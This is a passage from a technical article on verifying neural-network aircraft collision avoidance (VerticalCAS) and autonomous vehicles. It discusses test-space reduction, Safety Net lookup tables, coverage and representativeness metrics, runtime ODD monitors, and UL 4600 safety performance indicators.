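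This failure depends on the pilot's delay, which is not among the five variables, and on the sequence of past advisories, which the reduction study compressed into one bin. A grid of encounter geometries could reach 100% coverage without revealing the failure. A similar problem arose in the analysis of HorizontalCAS, a companion system that advises turns. With position errors of up to 5%, the team could not prove the system safe, because it might keep switching between strong left and strong right turns.

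Reachability analysis can also justify an exclusion. For HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer excluded starting positions that were too close and looked for the largest remaining set from which the system could always avoid a near-collision. They suggest using such results to find regions where the advice does not affect safety, so that verification can concentrate on the rest. For VerticalCAS, this would replace the assumption that diverging aircraft are harmless with a proof for the states where they are.

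### Safety Nets and checking every grid point

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied the same system using the full grid. They trained nine new networks and compared each with the original table at all 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 combinations of altitude difference, the two vertical rates and τ, for a total of about 36.5 million checks. These combinations vary both variables that the reduction study held fixed.

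On average, the networks agreed with the table at 97.77% of the points. The remaining 2.23%, some 810,000 points, went into a lookup table of corrections, which the authors call a Safety Net. In operation, the system works in three steps:

1. Round the current state to the nearest grid point.
2. If that point is in the lookup table, give the advisory stored there.
3. Otherwise, use the network's advisory.

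The combined system therefore gives the same advice as the original table at every grid point. It needs about 223 megabytes of memory, nearly all of it for the corrections, and would fit on current aircraft computers. Less accurate networks would need a larger table of corrections, but the advice at the grid points would stay the same.

The guarantee applies to the rounded state. The grid has points at 3,000 and 4,000 feet but none between them, so the system treats an intruder 3,450 feet above as if it were 3,000 feet above. Near zero, the points are only 25 feet apart. The original table blends the scores of neighbouring points instead of rounding, so its advice between grid points can differ from that of the Safety Net.

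Agreement with the table also doesn't guarantee safety, because a perfect copy would reproduce any dangerous advice in the original. The table's scores balance the risk of a near-collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts, and they depend on assumed probabilities for how the aircraft move. Teuber and colleagues note that earlier researchers had shown the original proposal for ACAS X to be unsafe.

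For checking advice, though, the Safety Nets study shows that VerticalCAS hardly needs a reduction. One evaluation takes an average of 46.4 microseconds on an ordinary processor. By our calculation, evaluating the system once in each combination would take:

| Space | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Published reduced space | 76,416 | 3.5 seconds |
| Same space with nine previous advisories | 687,744 | 32 seconds |
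| No constraints, nine previous advisories | 1,728,000 | 80 seconds |
| Every combination in the study's grid | 55,296,000 | 43 minutes |

Even following every encounter to τ = 0 with the simple equation of motion would take only about 30 evaluations per combination, or 21 hours for all combinations, under one assumed pattern of pilot and intruder behaviour. More patterns would multiply the time, but a team could run them in parallel.

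Checking every combination can replace a reduction when the system has few inputs, each evaluation is fast, and the team knows the right answer for every point. VerticalCAS meets all three conditions, and its original table supplies the answers. If the network receives unrounded inputs, though, points between grid values remain unchecked. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) solves this for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, by rounding the inputs before they reach the network. The network then receives only values that have been checked, and verifying any safety property takes at most as long as evaluating every grid point.

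A reduction is still worthwhile when each test is slow. In FlightGear, pyCASX takes about a tenth of a second just to read the data for one aircraft. If every combination needed its own one-minute encounter in real time, 76,416 combinations would take 53 days and 55,296,000 would take 105 years. The actual times would be shorter because one encounter passes through many combinations.

### Did the reduction keep every safety-relevant combination?

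Stefani and colleagues conclude that their method cut the grid by about 60% "while preserving all safety-relevant combinations". The evidence doesn't support the quoted claim. The altitude limit removes states in which two moving aircraft are on course to collide, and the diverging rule removes states from which a wrong advisory could cause a near-collision within seconds. Fixing the previous advisory merges networks that a later user would need to distinguish, since some networks of this type are safe and others are not.

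Stefani and colleagues present the case study as a proof of concept for a sequence of steps, and they chose ranges and bins to demonstrate the process rather than to certify a product. They state that the case study assumed equal criticality throughout and did not use grouping. The study succeeds as a demonstration of how to count combinations, apply constraints and list untested cases, and its published numbers are detailed enough for others to recalculate.

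The choice of ranges would matter more in a real certification. The study's τ runs to 60 seconds, but the published VerticalCAS table stops at 40. By our calculation, 32,000 of the 76,416 remaining combinations, or 42%, have a τ above 40 seconds. A team that tested the published networks in those bins would be testing them outside the range of their training data. The grid also leaves out altitude differences and vertical rates that the table covers.

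The researchers could test their claim with material they already have. The Safety Nets study, which several of them co-wrote, comes with open-source networks and a complete list of the points where each network disagrees with the table. They could apply the two constraints to that list and count the errors in the removed region for each previous advisory. Errors that send the ownship towards the intruder would show which exclusions to reverse. If there were no such errors, the claim would be supported for those networks, at least at the grid points and to the extent that the table is safe.

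## Recording the reduction and keeping it valid in operation

A team needs a written record of its reduction, with one entry for every parameter it fixed, every group it formed and every set of combinations it removed. If these details are scattered across scripts and meeting notes, a reviewer can't repeat the calculation, and the team may not notice when an assumption stops being true. Stefani and colleagues published the ranges, bins and constraints of the VerticalCAS reduction, so anyone can recalculate it.

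### An audit record

Here are two entries for the VerticalCAS study, as a reviewer might complete them after the checks in the previous section:

| | Altitude limit | Previous advisory |
|---|---|---|
| What the team removed | Altitude differences above 100 + 53.3τ feet (39,168 of 192,000 combinations) | The distinction between nine previous advisories (eight of every nine combinations) |
| Reason | Low-risk: no near-collision can follow in time | Redundant: the variable does not describe the encounter geometry |
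| Evidence | Formula for vertical motion, with the intruder in level flight | Expert judgement |
| Check | Recalculation with a climbing or descending intruder | Formal analysis of eight networks by Teuber and colleagues |
| Result | Holds only for a level intruder, and only up to τ = 0 | Two networks safe and six unsafe against a level intruder |
| Remaining uncertainty | How often intruders climb or descend | Whether the networks in this project differ in the same way |
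| Depends on | Aircraft performance | The version of the networks |
| Accepted by | Nobody yet; restrict to level intruders or widen the limit | Nobody; restore the nine bins |

The first entry shows why the reason needs exact wording. The removed combinations can occur, but they physically cannot lead to a near-collision if the intruder flies level. Stefani and colleagues state this condition next to their formula and explain how to adjust the limit for a climbing or descending intruder. But their table of variables lists intruder vertical rates of up to 3,200 ft/min, so someone who read only that table and the final count would not know that the limit applies only to intruders in level flight.

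The person who accepts an entry should have the authority to accept the risk and should not be the engineer who proposed the reduction. If combinations were removed because they are unlikely, the entry also needs to give their estimated probability, so that the team can add it to the total probability already omitted. Rejected proposals are also worth keeping, because somebody will probably suggest them again.

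### Reporting coverage with both denominators

A team can raise its coverage by running tests or by removing untested combinations. In the VerticalCAS study, removing the 74,415 combinations that remained uncovered would have raised coverage from 2.62% to 100% without a single new test. Reporting coverage of the original grid as well makes this visible:

| Space | Combinations | Coverage by existing data | Coverage by one test in each combination of the reduced space |
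|---|---|---|---|
| All bins | 55,296,000 | 0.01–0.11% | 0.14% |
| Two variables reduced to one bin | 192,000 | 3.36% | 39.8% |
| After both constraints | 76,416 | 2.62% | 100% |

The first figure for existing data is a range because the study does not report which previous advisories the data contain. All the percentages in the last column are correct. The 100% means the team has finished its planned tests. The 0.14% shows how much of the safety argument depends on the reduction rather than on tests.

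Even with both denominators, a reviewer can't compare percentages between projects. *Coverage-Driven Verification* describes what appear to be the same 1.97 million rows of VerticalCAS simulations, but counts each parameter separately and uses different ranges. Stefani and colleagues report that the data fill 90% of the relative-altitude bins and all the time bins, instead of 3.36% of the combinations. To compare two projects, a reviewer has to count both sets of tests on one grid, with the same parameters, ranges, bins, constraints and interaction strength.

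### Measuring representativeness

Coverage doesn't show whether the data resemble normal operation, which EASA also expects. *Coverage-Driven Verification* measures this for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. The method first needs a target distribution for each parameter, which gives the share of the data that each value should have. Engineers use the first of these sources that is available:

1. Data from real operation.
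2. Data from simulations that represent operation well.
3. An assumption with a physical basis, such as a uniform or normal distribution.
4. Expert knowledge or an existing standard.

If no source is available, they mark the parameter as undefined and investigate further. They also document where each target came from. The study relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. For example, it assumed a normal distribution for the ownship's vertical rate, because aircraft seldom climb or descend at extreme rates. For time to closest approach, it assumed a uniform distribution, because the time counts down steadily while the simulator records at fixed intervals.

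The chi-squared test is a standard way to compare data with a target. It divides the range into bins and calculates

χ² = sum over all bins of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

If χ² is above a certain limit, the test rejects the claim that the data follow the target. But χ² grows with the number of records even when the percentages stay the same. Suppose the target puts half the records in each of two bins, and the data put 50.2% in one and 49.8% in the other. With 1,000 records, χ² is 0.016, far below the usual limit of 3.84. With 1.97 million records, it is about 32, so the test rejects the claim over a difference that few engineers would worry about. In the study, the test rejected even the almost perfectly uniform time parameter for VerticalCAS, for every number of bins the researchers tried.

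Stefani and colleagues therefore switched to two measures of how large the mismatch is. The first is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = sum over all bins of P × ln(P/Q)

where P is the target share of a bin and Q is its share of the data. It is zero for a perfect match and large when the data contain too little of something that should be common. An empty bin would make it infinite, so the study replaces a share of zero with one in a million. Each empty bin that should hold 1% of the data then adds about 0.09.

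The second measure is Cramér's V, which the study defines as √(χ²/n), where n is the number of records. V is 0.004 for both sample sizes in the two-bin example. The study rates a KL divergence below 0.05 or a V below 0.10 as excellent, and a divergence of at least 0.50 or a V of at least 0.40 as a fail. These are the researchers' guidance values, not regulatory limits.

| System and parameter | Target | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
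|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS: relative altitude | Normal | 90% | 1.038 (fail) | 0.168 (good) |
| VerticalCAS: ownship's vertical rate | Normal | 64% | 1.551 (fail) | 0.236 (moderate) |
| VerticalCAS: time | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| HorizontalCAS: range to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
| HorizontalCAS: bearing | Uniform | 99% | 1.116 (fail) | 0.278 (moderate) |
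| HorizontalCAS: relative heading | Uniform | 95% | 1.160 (fail) | 0.556 (fail) |
| HorizontalCAS: intruder's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.044 (excellent) | 0.020 (excellent) |
| HorizontalCAS: time | Uniform | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) |

Relative altitude fills nearly all its bins but matches its target distribution poorly. Most of the simulated aircraft were within 500 feet of each other vertically, while the target spreads over 2,800 feet in both directions. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of target partly explains the mismatch, since realistic encounters also concentrate at small altitude differences. A fail can therefore mean that either the data or the target is wrong, and only data from real operation can show which.

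The published values of V also need checking. For the time parameter in VerticalCAS, a V of 0.0013 with at most 1.97 million records implies a χ² of at most about 3.3, which is too small for the test to reject with any number of bins. A likely explanation is that the software also divided V by the square root of one less than the number of bins, which is about 10 for 100 bins. If so, the corrected V for relative altitude would be about 1.7, all three parameters on which the measures disagree would fail on both, and range to intruder would drop from excellent to moderate.

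Both measures examine one parameter at a time, so they can't detect missing combinations. The earlier suite of 800 tests never combined high speed, dense fog and a slippery road, but it would score perfectly against a target that splits the tests evenly across each parameter's values.

### Why an evenly filled grid can be unrepresentative

Suppose a parameter has four bins that make up 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of operation, and a team runs 250 tests in each. Every bin has plenty of tests, so the data are complete. But the KL divergence between the operational and test distributions is 0.53, which would be a fail by the study's criteria. Averaging the failure rate over all these tests would give the rarest bin 12.5 times its proper weight and the most common bin about a third of its proper weight.

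The team can correct the average with Wiesbrock's weighting. If it can run more tests, it can keep the even set for finding failures and use a second set, sampled according to expected use, to estimate how often the system fails.

### Turning assumptions into runtime monitors

Vehicles and aircraft can still encounter combinations that the team left out of its tests. The system should detect such a combination when it occurs and respond in a way that the team has defined in advance. Each entry in the record therefore needs a signal that reveals the combination, a threshold and a response:

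| Excluded combination | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Falling snow at 25 °C | Camera detects snow while the thermometer reads 25 °C | Treat the thermometer as faulty |
| More than 80 km/h in heavy rain | Rain sensor and speed | Slow to 80 km/h, and do the same if the rain sensor fails |
| Intruder climbing or descending | Intruder's vertical rate | Switch to a collision-avoidance system tested for such intruders |

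Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, work through an example of automated trucks driving between logistics hubs. Their ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. To argue that leaving the ODD is safe, they need three claims: the truck measures snowfall and road type correctly, it recognises that the values are outside the ODD, and it then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Their general template for such arguments lacked the third claim, so they had to add it.

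All three steps must succeed for the truck to respond correctly to heavy snow. If it detects the snow 95% of the time, classifies it correctly 99% of the time and completes the manoeuvre 98% of the time, the full response succeeds about 92% of the time, assuming each rate applies once the previous step has succeeded. The truck would therefore fail to complete the response in about 78 of every 1,000 encounters with heavy snow.

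A minimal risk manoeuvre brings the vehicle to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that the system moves outside its ODD when it reaches the border and starts this manoeuvre. The truck may therefore have to stop in heavy snow, where nobody has tested its normal driving. The team can leave out most heavy-snow tests, but it still has to test the stop in those conditions. It also has to check where the truck stops, because a stationary truck in a motorway lane may still pose an unacceptable risk.

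The response can start earlier and be milder than a stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitoring that detects an approaching limit and reduces the vehicle's functions before normal driving becomes unsafe. For example, a truck could slow down in moderate snow and take the next exit.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) makes operation outside the defined conditions a separate part of the safety case. The developer has to show that the system remains sufficiently safe there, whether a human has taken over as planned or the system has left its domain unexpectedly.

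Some exclusions are unsuitable for monitoring because the excluded combination occurs too often. The VerticalCAS study, for example, excludes states in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. A monitor for this exclusion would withdraw the system's advice in the middle of a successful manoeuvre. The team has to test these states or prove them safe.

### Exclusions that the system cannot sense

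A monitor can't enforce an exclusion if the system has no signal for it. Black ice may look like a wet road to a camera, for example, and a vehicle may measure the lack of grip only once it starts to slide. The team has several options:

- Add a sensor, or use information from outside the vehicle, such as a road weather service.
- Exclude a wider condition that the vehicle can measure, such as all driving below 3 °C, after checking that this really contains the dangerous cases.
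- Put the combination back into the tests and make the system safe in it.

If none of these is feasible, the exclusion rests only on the hope that the combination will not occur. The record should then list the combination as an accepted risk, with an estimate of how often it will occur.

For learned components, the limits may be hard to express as sensor readings. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a system's ODD does not always match the range of data its learned components can handle. A runway image can be unlike anything in the training data even when the weather, light and altitude are all permitted.

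Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to recognise such inputs by how much they differ from the training data. They can also help when the world changes during a system's lifetime, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) expects. However, a detector that is itself a neural network needs its own training and safety evidence. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* left such detectors out of its comparison for this reason, noting that they would need another ODD.

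When an excluded condition is rare, false alarms can also far outnumber correct ones. Suppose the condition occurs in one of every 10,000 minutes of driving. A detector recognises it in 95% of those minutes but raises an alarm in one of every 1,000 ordinary minutes. In a million minutes, it gives 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If each alarm made the vehicle stop on a motorway, the monitor could easily cause more harm than it prevents. A mild first response, such as slowing down while a second sensor checks for the condition, makes a sensitive detector more practical.

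### Field feedback under UL 4600

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products that requires a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use and environment. The third edition added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020), a slide deck on the standard, describes feedback after deployment as essential. The slides include questions about whether the system behaves safely, the assumptions in the safety case are true, and field data look as expected.

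The standard's main tool for this is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that is tied to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), UL 4600 requires developers to include indicators in the safety case, collect violations and use the results to improve the product. Developers must also link the data to the product configuration that produced them, and consider whether a software update requires new indicators. The standard also calls for indicators that give warning before anyone is harmed, so counting accidents is not enough.

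An exclusion for rarity can be turned into such an indicator. If a team assumed that at most one trip in 100,000 enters a removed combination, it should expect no more than ten such trips in a million. If that assumption holds, 16 or more would occur less than 5% of the time, so 16 is a reasonable threshold. As with the 3/n rule, the team should fix the number of trips in advance. For an exclusion based on physical impossibility, the threshold is one confirmed occurrence.

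Loba and colleagues suggest two indicators for their trucks: the share of heavy snowfall that the sensors miss, and the share of minimal risk manoeuvres that end in a minimal risk condition. Measuring the first requires an independent source, such as weather records, because the truck's own data won't include snowfall its sensors missed.

Ratiu and colleagues note that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within its threshold, and that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all. They propose indicators for the indicators themselves. For example, if a crash occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator, the set is missing something important.

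When an indicator crosses its threshold, the operator can reduce speed to increase safety margins, close certain areas to the vehicles or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet while engineers look for the cause. Sometimes the threshold itself was wrong. Loba and colleagues expect this early in commercial service and allow for recalibration. But a team can eliminate any recorded violation by moving the threshold, so recalibration needs the same approval as the original exclusion.

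### What reopens the reduction

| Event | What the team should recheck |
|---|---|
| New model version | Fixed parameters, groups, low-risk exclusions and bins, because all of them depend on how the system behaves |
| New or relocated sensors | The parameter list, groups based on what sensors detect, and every monitor that uses the old sensors |
| Wider ODD | Ranges, bins, constraints and target distributions |
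| Incident or near miss | The entry that covers those conditions, and every other entry with the same reasoning |
| Operating data in a removed region | The estimate or assumption behind the exclusion, and whether the monitor responded |

Loba and colleagues point out that a new standard or law, or a better safety mechanism, can also require changes to the safety argument. An event may affect only some entries. Retraining a network would require the team to repeat its comparison of the networks, but a correct altitude limit would remain valid because retraining does not change how fast an aircraft can climb.

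A small extension of the ODD can require a great deal of new testing. In the grid of ten parameters with five bins each, adding a sixth bin to one parameter creates 1,953,125 new combinations, and coverage falls from 100% to 83%. The extension can also invalidate earlier exclusions. A team that excluded pedestrians because its vehicles used only motorways has to restore those combinations when it adds city streets, even if the software has not changed.

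After an incident, the team should search the record for exclusions made for the same reason, as well as for the condition involved. The Uber system in Tempe did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Adding tests for such pedestrians would address that case, but other exclusions might also assume that people obey the law, for example that cyclists stop at red lights or that drivers don't reverse on a slip road. If the record lists the assumption behind each exclusion, the team can find every exclusion that depends on it.
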